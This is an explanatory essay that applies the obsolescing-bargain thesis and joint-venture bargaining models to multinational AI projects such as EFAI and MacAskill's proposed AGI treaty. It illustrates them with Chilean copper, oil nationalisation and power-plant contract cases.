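# Obsolescing bargains and joint-venture instability as models for shared AI projects

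## What is a shared AI project, and what makes a bargain shift?

In a shared AI project, several states or companies jointly fund, build and control advanced AI systems. The members agree at the outset who pays, who votes and who owns the results, and those terms come under strain if some members later grow much stronger than others. Scholars of business and politics have studied similar strains for about half a century in deals between foreign investors and host governments, and in businesses that firms from different countries own together.

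Seven European countries and the European Commission launched a project of this kind, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The founders want a non-profit laboratory, committed to open science, for research that takes too long for venture capital and too much computing power for universities. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first round will provide more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the German firm Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the type of chip on which developers train AI models.

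EFAI is planned as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which several EU states can run a digital project together. It still needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Terms on exit and ownership do not appear to be public yet, so it is unclear what a departing country would owe, whether it could keep a copy of a trained model, who would own the models and inventions, and how the companies' rights would compare with the states'. Ownership matters because the founders hope that the laboratory's work will lead to private companies. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier announced what looks like a forerunner, due to start in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations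 (CFG), a think tank, supported the idea in its brief on that plan, *Frontier AI initiative*, but warned that the founders would have to deal with intellectual property, cross-border data flows and how to shift resources between research projects that mature at different speeds.

### Two proposals on paper

The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out the terms in much more detail. His research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) contains a draft plain-English treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

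The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no votes.

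A simple majority settles most matters, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, which include amending the treaty and releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, just above two-thirds. The US could therefore block any change in the terms but would need broad support from others to pass one.

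Half of the project's computing power would sit on US soil and half on the territory of other founders, with kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover. The project would own the models, and members could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without its approval. The draft has no withdrawal clause, but it does set a deadline for renegotiation. MacAskill treats the treaty as interim, with definitive arrangements due no later than five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. Members could therefore be bargaining over the permanent terms after the technology has changed how much they need each other.

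A shared AI project without the US starts short of computing capacity. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with serious researchers, data and computers but too little scale to keep up with the leading developers alone. It puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Talent is less concentrated. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China.

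The partnership would run a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and link other national computing centres to them. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion. Abecassis and colleagues leave much of the rest to its founders, including whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or release them. They name no founding members and propose no voting shares or exit terms. That is understandable in a memo meant to interest governments, but it leaves open the terms that a growing member would want to change.

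Countries have a reason to pool their money to train an AI model because training costs the same however many people use the model. The companion article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies, which each country can pay for itself. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries would each gain $5 billion from having such a model. Neither would build it alone, because it would cost more than that country would gain. Together they would gain $10 billion for $6.6 billion, leaving $3.4 billion to share.

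The size of the saving is hard to predict because cost estimates vary so widely. Abecassis and colleagues put a leading training run in 2026 at about $1.1 billion, roughly EFAI's whole opening budget, and note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion. MacAskill writes of a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Higher costs strengthen the case for sharing until even the group cannot pay. EFAI may avoid part of this problem, since its founders say they want to look beyond large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and a new method need not cost as much as the old one at full scale. The contrast with existing plans is clear for computing time, since 100 million GPU hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half the 24,000 in Jupiter, a single German public supercomputer.

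### What each side could get elsewhere

A party's outside option is the best it could do, alone or with others, if it left the deal. For a mid-sized country, Abecassis and colleagues describe three alternatives to a partnership: buying access to closed foreign models, running models whose weights are openly available, or paying for a national champion. They consider all three poor because of dependence, lag or expense. But those judgements can change. A country has less to lose by leaving each time an openly available model narrows the gap with the best closed ones.

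The US's outside option is to build AGI alone. Much of MacAskill's argument for why Washington would join consists of ways other countries could make that option worse. Countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. They could also improve their own position by starting a rival "Airbus for AGI", and MacAskill advises them to form a coalition before they negotiate. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close.

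Outside options shape the division of the gains as well as the decision to join. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two bargainers that economists still use as a starting point. Let V be the value that A and B create together, and let a and b be their outside options. The joint surplus is V − a − b, the value that exists only because they cooperate. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options as large as possible. When the parties divide a fixed sum, that product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

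A receives a + (V − a − b)/2, and B receives b + (V − a − b)/2.

Take a project worth 100 in which A grows stronger while B stands still.

| Joint value | A's outside option | B's outside option | Joint surplus | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 85 | 20 | −5 | no deal | no deal |
| 200 | 85 | 20 | 95 | 132.5 | 67.5 |

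In the second row the project is as productive as before, but B gets 20 points less because A could now do well without B. In the third row the two outside options add up to 105, so no division of the project's 100 can satisfy both partners. Conceding more would not help B, because A would need at least 85, leaving B with 15, and B can get 20 on its own.

In the last row, the outside options are the same but joint value has doubled, so there is again a surplus to share and the project survives A's growth. Its survival depends on whether joint value outgrows the sum of the outside options. A member can become far stronger and still have good reason to stay if cooperation has also become more valuable. B now receives 67.5, more than the 50 it began with, but its share of the total has dropped from a half to about a third. A government in B's place might gain from staying and still find that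 choice hard to defend at home, particularly if votes are allocated by share.

Some theories of bargaining give different figures. In some models where the parties trade offers over time, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than what its owner would have got anyway, so in the second row A would receive 60 instead of 70. The condition for a deal is the same in both kinds of model. In a project with seven or nine members, some could also leave together and start again without the rest, a possibility that no two-party formula covers.

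### Money already spent and promises about the future

Members' outside options also depend on what they have already invested. A sunk investment is money already spent that a member cannot recover by leaving. A specific investment is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Investments are often both sunk and specific. If several countries pay for a data centre on one member's territory, the others cannot take it with them when they leave, and software or security systems that suit only the joint project lose most of their value if it breaks up. Members have less to lose early on if their pledges fall due year by year. A country that stopped supplying computing time to EFAI after one year would have contributed only that year's hours.

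Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made a sunk, specific investment. Suppose A must spend 30 on a facility that will yield 100 with B's cooperation. Without B, A could resell the facility for 10, and B's outside option is worth nothing. Before A spends the money, the net gain is 70, and an even split gives each side 35. Afterwards, the 30 is sunk and A's outside option is the resale value of 10, which leaves a surplus of 90. A new Nash split gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. After subtracting the 30 it spent, A makes 25 instead of the 35 it expected. If the facility had cost 60, A would lose 5. If A foresaw that loss, it would not build, and the two sides would miss out on a joint gain of 40.

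B could promise never to reopen the terms, and both sides might prefer that promise to be binding. Companies can put such a promise in a contract and enforce it in court. Sovereign states often have no court that can compel them. This creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot commit now to not using that strength. If B in the table had to close its national AI programme to join, its outside option would fall from 20 to zero. Once A's outside option reached 60, the split would be 80 to 20, and B would have no more than it would have had alone. At 70, B would get 15 and would have done better to stay out, although the project would still be worth more than the two could have made separately.

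MacAskill's limit on training outside the project could put smaller members in B's position. The limit would also bind the US, and the voting rules would give the other members some protection in return. But the US would have half the computing power at home and could probably restart its own programme faster than New Zealand could. MacAskill does not make this comparison, which is an inference from the bargaining model.

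The obsolescing bargain is the thesis that a deal favouring a foreign investor weakens once the investment is sunk. The investor loses bargaining power because it cannot withdraw its assets, even if neither party has become more capable. Research on international joint ventures focuses more on changes in the partners, for instance when one learns the other's skills and no longer needs it. A shared AI project could face both pressures at once if members pay for data centres in each other's countries while their engineers learn from one another. No published work seems to apply the obsolescing bargain directly to such a project, so applying its findings here is an inference. The comparison is also imperfect. A mining company does not help govern its host country, whereas every state in EFAI may be both host and investor. A firm that tires of a joint venture can usually sell its stake, but a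 government may find it much harder to sell its seat in a project that it regards as a matter of sovereignty.

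## Why do host governments rewrite deals after investors have built?

Raymond Vernon set out the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which presented the main results of a Harvard project on multinational companies. He kept returning to the friction between these companies and states for nearly thirty years, as Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000).

The argument began with mines and oil fields in developing countries. A government has ore in the ground but needs a foreign company's capital and engineers to extract it. The company could invest in another country instead, and nobody yet knows whether the mine will be profitable. The company can therefore hold out for low taxes, a long concession and the right to send its profits home. The government accepts these terms because otherwise the mine would not be built.

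Once the company has built a shaft or a smelter, it cannot take it away, so it has less to threaten with. If the mine does well, terms that once looked necessary start to look too generous. In his last book, Vernon summed up the host's attitude after entry as "What have you done for me lately?" According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), the government is most likely to sour on the deal when the project earns far more than either side expected and large profits go abroad. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and local firms appear that might replace the foreign one. The government asks for higher taxes, then perhaps for a share of the ownership, and in the extreme case it takes the whole mine.

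### Sunk cost, good news and learning

This account combines three changes that could each happen alone. Each alters a different term in Nash's bargaining formula.

From the day construction ends, an investor that leaves loses the money it sank into the project. This weakens its bargaining position even if the government has learned nothing about copper mining. Governments have expropriated mining and oil companies more often than those industries' share of investment would suggest. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) lists sunk costs among the explanations, along with volatile mineral prices.

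Success changes what both sides believe the project is worth. Suppose a search for ore costs $100 million and succeeds one time in four. Ignoring interest, the investor must take $400 million out of each success to break even. But once the ore is found, the government sees a company that put in $100 million and is taking out $400 million. The three failures, perhaps in other countries, do not appear in the government's accounts. A new tax of $200 million would leave the successful mine very profitable, but no company that expected such a tax would have searched for the ore.

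A host government depends less on foreign investors as its own people learn to do their work. A government that cannot run a mine has reason to tax it heavily but little reason to expel the only people who can run it. Expulsion becomes attractive when national engineers can keep the mine producing.

These causes call for different remedies. An investor can limit its sunk cost by building in stages. The two sides can prepare for unexpectedly high profits by agreeing in advance on a tax rate that rises with profits, so that the host's share grows without anyone breaking the agreement. Neither measure helps much against a host that has learned to run the business itself.

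### Chilean copper

Much of the early evidence for Vernon's argument comes from Theodore Moran's work on Chile, especially *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975). Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned the largest mines. The base tax rate on mining was 33% in the early 1940s. By the mid-1960s the companies were paying between 67% and 83%, according to EBSCO's history of the nationalisation. In the late 1950s the government relied on the large mines for over 80% of its foreign-currency revenue, as Edwards reports in *Expropriation Without Compensation* (2025).

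The rise was not steady. A 1955 law replaced a flat 65% tax with a schedule that started at 75% and fell to 50% for a company that doubled its output. Anaconda had argued that better terms would bring in new investment, and it did invest. According to Moran's earlier article, *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973), Kennecott told the Chilean Congress that it planned no substantial investment whatever the incentives, and this refusal strengthened Chile's determination to take over the company's mine, El Teniente, once the country had the skills.

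Eduardo Frei became president in 1964 with a plan for the state to buy into the mines. Kennecott surprised the government's negotiators by offering 51% of El Teniente, and the sale went through in 1967. The terms appear in *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), a blog history whose main figures agree with Moran's. The government cut the tax rate on the mine from over 80% to 44% and let Kennecott manage it for at least ten years. Kennecott put in no money beyond the $80 million that Chile had paid for the shares, which it lent to the joint venture. The US Export-Import Bank lent another $110 million.

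Anaconda at first refused to sell and promised higher output instead. But the copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and Chilean politicians on the left complained that the companies were sharing in a windfall that belonged to the country. Anaconda gave in that year and sold 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador and 25% of the smaller Exótica. The government also changed the tax rules for all the mines so that Chile would receive 91% of any revenue from prices above 60 cents.

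Chile took the rest two years later, in July 1971. Under the socialist president Salvador Allende, Congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment that nationalised the large mines and cancelled the joint-venture contracts. The amendment let Allende deduct "excessive profits" from the compensation, and he defined these as profits above 12% of book value in any year since 1955. By that calculation, El Teniente owed Chile $310 million and Chuquicamata owed $77 million. The cap penalised high profits years after they were earned, and Edwards objects that the calculation made no allowance for the risk of expropriation. Using a 10% cost of capital, Edwards values El Teniente's equity at $666 million, about twice the official book value.

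All three of Vernon's causes are visible here, though the evidence on learning is more mixed. Taxes rose for two decades while Chile still needed foreigners to run the mines, which looks like the effect of sunk cost. The demands of the late 1960s followed a price boom. As for learning, Chile mined about 712,000 tonnes in 1971, 13% more than in the companies' best year, but Moran also notes reports of sharply higher costs, and the companies had planned to reach 1,054,000. Norman Gall, writing in *Dissent*, saw trouble at Exótica as a sign that the industry still depended on foreign technology. Chile had still learned enough to keep existing mines running, and a government may not need to know more than that before it seizes one.

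Ideology is an obvious rival explanation, but it seems to explain the refusal to pay better than it explains the takeover. Conservatives also voted for the amendment, and Moran describes a movement for nationalisation that reached well beyond Allende's coalition. However, Thomas and Worrall, the economists whose model comes next, list Chile among the expropriations that were mainly political. Kurien (2006), in *Multinationals and the State*, finds that the obsolescing bargain fits the case better than the theory that poor states are helpless against multinationals, but also calls ideology a driving force.

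Kennecott did well out of its Chilean mine despite losing it. Chile paid nothing for the company's remaining 49%, which Kennecott valued at about $178 million. But Kennecott recovered at least $93 million, the $80 million it had lent the venture plus interest, because it had insured the loan with the US government and made the Chilean state guarantee it. It had also collected about $115 million in profits since 1964 on a business whose net worth had been $69 million. These facts can reconcile the claim by Eden and colleagues, citing Moran, that Kennecott received nearly full compensation with Edwards's claim that it received none.

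### A bargain without courts

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, explain why anyone would invest in a mine that the government can always seize. They model the deal as a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Each year the investor chooses an amount I to put in, which produces output r(I). The host can take the agreed payment t or seize the whole output. If it seizes, the investor never comes back, and in the basic version the host cannot run the project alone. Let V′ be the value, at the start of next year, of everything the host can expect from then on if it behaves, and let δ be the discount factor, so that with δ = 0.8 a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today. A host that does not mind risk will keep its word if

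t + δV′ ≥ r(I), or equivalently δV′ ≥ r(I) − t.

A host government will keep to a deal only if future cooperation is worth at least as much to it as seizing the output now. When output is uncertain, this has to be true in the years of highest output as well as in average ones.

Investment starts too low because a bigger project gives the host more to seize. The investor could deter seizure by paying the host well every year, but it does better by promising large payments later. A payment due in year four is worth more to the host in year three than in year one, so the host has more to lose as the payment approaches, and the investor can safely invest more. Meanwhile, the investor's own prospects get worse because it has fewer years left in which it pays nothing.

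Suppose that output is 20√I, in millions of dollars. The best investment is then 100, which yields 200 and a net gain of 100 a year. With δ = 0.8 for both sides, the investor's most profitable plan looks like this:

| Year | Investment | Output | Paid to host | Value to host of keeping the deal | Value to investor of all profits from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 361 |
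| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 131 | 354 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 0 | 164 | 333 |
| 4 onward | 100 | 200 | 41 | 205 | 295 |

In each of the first three years, the host would gain exactly as much by waiting as by seizing, which is just enough to stop it. If the investor put in the full 100 at once, it would have to promise the host 200 from the start and would keep only 300. The best plan with the same terms every year, an investment of 64 and a payment of 32, is worth 320 to the investor. Delaying the payments to the host raises that to 361. The investor's yearly profit grows from 77 to 97 before dropping to 59, but the value of its future profits declines throughout.

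In this example, the host's take rises from nothing to 41 by year four because both sides planned the increase from the beginning, and nobody breaks a promise. An observer who arrived that year might well conclude that the host had broken the original deal. Thomas and Worrall get this result without any change in what the host knows or can do. A rising host share is therefore weak evidence of hold-up unless one also knows what the parties expected when they signed.

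The agreement depends on patience. In the example, investment can reach the efficient level of 100 only if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.4, it would stop at 64, by which point the investor would earn nothing. Thomas and Worrall also work out a case where half the years yield nothing and the other half yield double. Average output is the same, but the threshold rises to two-thirds because the deal has to hold in the boom years. That fits the pressure on Anaconda when copper prices climbed. The threat never to return is also weak, since an investor might be tempted back after a seizure. When Thomas and Worrall allow only threats that the two sides would not later want to renegotiate, the threshold in the steady case rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, but investment and payments follow the same pattern.

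A host becomes harder to satisfy as it learns to run the project itself. Thomas and Worrall note that a host able to do so, even badly, would add a term to the right-hand side of the constraint, because it would gain more from a seizure. Suppose running the project alone after a seizure would be worth a total of 50 to the host, counted from the following year. To sustain full investment from the start with equal yearly payments, the investor would have to pay 48 a year instead of 40. If running it alone were worth 450, no deal would hold at any level of investment, even though cooperation would be worth 500. The two sides could share the extra 50 if a court enforced the contract, but without one they lose it because the host cannot credibly promise to leave this year's output alone.

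### What protects an investor

An investor can deter seizure by making it less rewarding or by making future cooperation worth more. Control of downstream markets makes seizure less rewarding, since a host gains little from a product it cannot sell. Copper companies had little of this protection because Chile could sell to anyone at the London price. Oil companies were better protected. When Iraq nationalised its oil in 1972, the foreign consortium threatened buyers with legal action and Iraq had to offer a discount, according to press reports that Moran collected.

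Kennecott tried to protect itself in this way. It sold future copper under long contracts to European and Asian customers and raised $45 million by selling banks the right to collect the payments. Its local head said the aim was that "nobody expropriates Kennecott without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents". Investment treaties, where they exist, add a further penalty.

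When technology keeps changing, a host government has more reason to cooperate, because if it seizes a plant it loses access to the next design. Factories may therefore be safer than mines, and Kobrin (1987) tested this idea on 563 factories in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, add that manufacturers can spread production over several countries so that no single government holds all of it.

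New capital that the host still wants has a similar effect. Chile offered lower tax rates in 1955 and 1967, when it hoped for expansion. Some investors therefore hold money back. Moran found that chemical companies built in stages that made no engineering or economic sense, so that they would have something new to offer when the host pressed them. This costs money and stops working once the last stage is complete.

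### Who would be the host in a shared AI project?

Applying Vernon's model to AI is an inference. In his model, the host government controls the territory but at first lacks capital and skill. In a shared AI project, one member might fit that whole description, or different members might each fit part of it.

The closest match to Vernon's case would be a leading developer that builds data centres in a smaller member country. MacAskill's draft treaty could produce this arrangement, because it puts half the computing power in founding countries other than the US. The smaller country could seize the buildings and the chips, but it would lose access to the developer's next model and perhaps to replacement chips, and the hardware would age. That would leave it in a weaker position than Chile was, because a mine stays useful for decades without help from its former owner.

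Money might also flow the other way, with smaller members helping to pay for data centres in the country that already leads. Under MacAskill's draft the US would host the other half of the computing power, so it would be the host in Vernon's sense but would already have the skills that his host needs years to acquire. The early period in which the investor dictates terms might never occur. The smaller members would have the most leverage before they paid, and the US could resemble the host in the example whose value alone is 450, which is too capable for any promise to be credible. Paying in instalments would help the smaller members a little. Continuing to supply something the US could not easily replace, such as lithography machines, would probably help more. MacAskill's kill switches and divided model weights would instead reduce what a seizure would yield.

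EFAI has less of this problem with hardware, because a country that withdrew its public computers would not capture money that the others had already spent. The trained model is the exposed asset, but unlike a shipment of copper, it can be copied, so a member that takes a copy does not leave the others without one. But if one member holds the only complete set of weights, that member is in the host government's position, wherever the computers are.

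The length of the project may matter more than its location. Thomas and Worrall assume that cooperation can go on indefinitely. They point out that if there were a known final period, the host would certainly seize the output, so the investor would never start. Members of an AI project might believe that a particular system will leave the strongest member with no need for the others. Future cooperation would then lose value just as the system became most worth seizing, and members who expected this would hesitate to fund the work leading up to it.

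## How often has the obsolescing bargain happened, and where has it failed to?

Expropriations of foreign companies in developing countries peaked in the 1970s and then fell sharply, according to counts by Stephen Kobrin that Michael Minor later extended. By 2004 many scholars of international business thought that Vernon's model was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues, who disagreed, attribute this view to repeated case studies of companies that had held on to their terms, and to governments competing to attract foreign investors they had once screened.

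The fall in the number of expropriations is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that has already taken over its oil industry has little left to expropriate, however strong its bargaining position. The count also leaves out governments that change a deal without seizing anything, as Chile did when it doubled mining companies' taxes before 1971. A proper test would include these changes, as well as the deals that survived.

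Oil provides the best evidence on timing. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The price result fits Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a deal has to survive the boom years, when there is most to seize. It also suggests that sunk cost alone cannot explain the timing, because an oil well is just as immovable when oil is cheap.

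Nationalisation wastes money in this model, so both sides could gain by agreeing on a higher tax instead. In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, an earlier version of the study, Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin argue that they fail to agree because the government cannot commit to leave the company alone and the company cannot commit to pay high taxes. Suppose a field would earn $10 billion under its foreign owner and $8 billion under a less skilled state company. A tax of $9 billion would leave both sides better off than a seizure. But if the government expects the company to find ways of paying less than $8 billion, it will take the field.

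Weak institutions probably make seizure more likely by removing obstacles to it, since governments with strong institutions want the money too. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models a country in which an elite and the mass of the population compete for power. The ruling group, whichever it is, benefits from each extra dollar of openly reported resource income that stays in the country. Democracies therefore have the same motive to renegotiate as autocracies, which fits Chile, where an elected Congress voted unanimously for nationalisation.

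### Two tests in manufacturing

Kobrin tested whether the same thing happened to factories, using a sample of 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of each subsidiary that the American parent owned. Many parents owned the maximum of 100%, so the analysis used a Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that pile up at a limit.

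Kobrin found that bargaining power helped to explain ownership, but found no built-in tendency for manufacturers to lose that power as mining companies had. Power could shift to the host country where technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's plants elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and production crossed borders, the company would lose power very slowly and might even gain it.

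*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) followed US and European manufacturers in India for fifteen years after restrictive legislation and found that, by contrast, the bargain did obsolesce. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Kobrin compared many subsidiaries at one time, while Vachani followed companies through time. If one company's stake falls from 100% to 74% and another's stays at 51%, comparing them only at the end makes the first look like the better bargainer, although it has lost about a quarter of its holding and the other has lost nothing. Vachani calls the level of ownership "static bargaining success" and the proportion retained "dynamic bargaining success", and found that some factors that help explain static success matter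 less for dynamic success, or affect it differently. Vernon's thesis is about change, so Vachani's dynamic measure is closer to it.

Kobrin's sample may also have missed some of the worst outcomes. Eleven of the firms Kobrin contacted no longer manufactured in developing countries, and he dropped them. If host governments had pushed some of them out, the sample would make factories look safer than they were. A third of the observations came from Brazil and Mexico, but controlling for those two countries barely changed the main results.

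Vachani's evidence has the opposite weakness, because it comes from a single country that had just passed a law against foreign ownership. It shows that manufacturers can lose ground over time, but not that they usually do. Ownership is also a rough guide to who won. As Kobrin notes, a 60% stake is a worse result for a company that wanted 100% than for one that wanted 66%. A company might also willingly sell shares in return for something it values more, so Vachani measured the benefits companies received for giving up equity.

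The studies agree that advanced technology helps companies keep their bargaining position. According to Eden and colleagues, the companies in Vachani's study that used more advanced technology, or had invested more, were better at holding on to their position over the long run. The result for investment fits poorly with the simplest version of Vernon's argument, in which more sunk capital means more exposure, but a large investor may also be harder to replace.

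### Power plants and the meaning of a broken contract

In the 1990s many developing countries invited private companies, often foreign, to build power plants. These projects seemed highly vulnerable to hold-up, since a power plant cannot move and usually has one customer, the state electricity company. Investors tried to protect themselves with contracts lasting 20 years or more. Many were "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer pays for the plant's capacity whether or not it needs the electricity. New deals fell from almost $14 billion in 1998 to $3 billion in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis.

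*The Experience with Independent Power Projects in Developing Countries* (Woodhouse, 2005) found that most governments in the study had reopened their contracts, but that investors did not always lose. The table combines these findings with those in the later *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (Woodhouse, 2006).

| Place | What happened to the contracts | How investors fared |
|---|---|---|
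| Mexico | They held as signed | Well |
| Egypt | They held, although a devaluation almost doubled their cost to the state | Well |
| Philippines | The government renegotiated 29 of 35 | Mostly well |
| Thailand | The government linked payments to the dollar after the 1997 crisis | Mostly well |
| Argentina | The government converted payments to pesos in 2002 | Badly, with almost 30 arbitration claims across all industries |
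| Tamil Nadu, India | The state utility paid less than the agreed price from 2001 | Badly, with arrears of at least $150 million at one point |

In Thailand, the change in terms rescued investors who had agreed to be paid in baht but owed dollars for fuel, equipment and loans. The original terms would have ruined them when the baht fell. The Philippine government asked for concessions during a financial emergency, yet investors kept rating the country highly. Woodhouse rates 28 plants in nine countries individually as investments: 18 positive, six mixed, three negative and one between mixed and negative. The five plants in Tamil Nadu did badly as a group. Woodhouse chose projects for their variety, so these figures are not a general success rate.

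Woodhouse argues that the large number of renegotiations does not prove Vernon right, because a contract's terms can come under pressure when circumstances change, even if the host has no more bargaining power than before. When demand for copper falls, the mining company simply sells less, but when demand for electricity falls under a take-or-pay contract, the state utility must keep paying for power that nobody wants, which leads to a dispute about the contract. A currency crisis can also cause a dispute if the contract sets prices in dollars.

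This correction is useful, but bargaining power still matters because the parties have to decide who will bear the loss from a shock. At Miezhouwan in China, demand had weakened by the time the plant was ready in 2001, and local authorities refused to certify it for commercial operation. The foreign owners had already built it and had to accept new terms. At another Chinese plant, Shajiao C, a partner linked to the provincial government had promised to cover losses from changes in regulation or electricity prices, and the foreign owners later sold their stake at a profit.

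Renegotiation is also common outside the developing world's power industry. GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20, found that 33% of the public–private partnerships it studied had been renegotiated. Many of those projects were still young, and the figure rose to 45% by the tenth year after the financing was in place. These figures show that a long contract has a substantial chance of changing even when nobody intended to break it. They don't measure how often governments exploit foreign investors, because they include domestic investors and changes that both sides wanted.

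### Treaties, arbitration and frozen laws

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise certain protections to each other's investors. An investor that believes the host state has broken the promise can usually take the dispute to international arbitration. Companies can also get some protection from their own contracts. *Beyond Boilerplate* (Mehranvar and Brauch, 2026) proposes public-interest safeguards for the arbitration clauses in such contracts.

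Arbitration makes seizure less profitable. If the host expects to pay damages D after a seizure, Thomas and Worrall's condition for keeping the deal becomes

t + δV′ ≥ r(I) − D.

In the earlier example with equal yearly payments, if expected damages were 50, the payment needed to make full investment safe would fall from 40 to 30. The treaty protects the investment but also reduces the amount the investor has to share.

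A host might gain from signing if the treaty brings in investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal show how this reasoning can harm hosts as a group. If a few poor countries sign and attract investors, their rivals have a reason to sign too. Once all have signed, none has an advantage over the others, and all have given up the freedom to change their deals. In this model, the treaties solve the hold-up problem but leave every host worse off.

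A stabilisation clause governs how later changes in the law affect a particular investment. A freezing clause keeps the old law in force for the investor, while an economic equilibrium clause applies the new law but requires the state to make up for its cost. *Efficient Contracting Between Foreign Investors and Host States* (Halabi, 2011) draws on a study of 76 contracts and 12 model contracts, and associates freezing clauses with natural resources and equilibrium clauses with power and infrastructure. Halabi argues that investors and states can manage the risk through such clauses without a treaty, and that treaties sometimes undermine a more careful bargain. The contracts are good evidence of what the parties thought they needed but weaker evidence that the clauses work, because a government may ignore even a well-designed clause.

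But a treaty does not always replace a stabilisation clause. In a 2007 case against Lithuania, which Halabi cites, the tribunal did not object to a change in the regulations because the investor had no stabilisation clause or similar agreement.

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, conclude that these protections have made Vernon's thesis out of date. Governments could once renegotiate a resource contract if prices rose, a discovery proved unexpectedly rich or the original terms were too generous. Now international agreements protect the investor, so governments must get the first contract right and include terms for future events. This is hard because the host has to win those terms before the investor has committed any money, when the host's position is weakest.

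The number of disputes suggests that the change is less complete than Sauvant and Wells claim. Shim, Jung and Owen's *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes* reports 66 investment disputes in 1990–99 and 785 in 2000–15, a rise from about seven a year to 49. It counts a case twice if investors from two countries bring it, but this barely affects the trend. Some of the increase must reflect the spread of treaties, which gave more investors the right to sue. Even so, governments kept taking actions that investors considered serious enough to justify an expensive legal case. In 2007, for instance, Ecuador required private oil companies to renegotiate contracts and in effect give up control of their assets without adequate compensation.

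A government can also withdraw from the treaty itself. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) discusses states that left investment treaties after rulings went against them. Treaties have made it more expensive to rewrite a deal, which probably prevents some attempts, but a promise not to change the terms is less reliable if the government can leave the treaty that enforces it.

### Bargaining that can favour either side

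Eden and colleagues accept that few bargains follow Vernon's path and offer a broader political bargaining model. They keep the three main parts of the older theory: what each side wants, what it has that the other needs, and what limits its freedom to act. They drop the assumption that power normally moves towards the host after the investor enters. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, often for a whole industry, and either side's position can improve from one round to the next.

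In Mexico's car industry, power shifted from the government to the foreign carmakers, the opposite of what Vernon expected. The government was strongest at the start, because the carmakers wanted access to Mexican buyers. Once they had built close ties with local suppliers and other firms, the government found it harder to act against them. The carmakers could also promise to transfer more technology.

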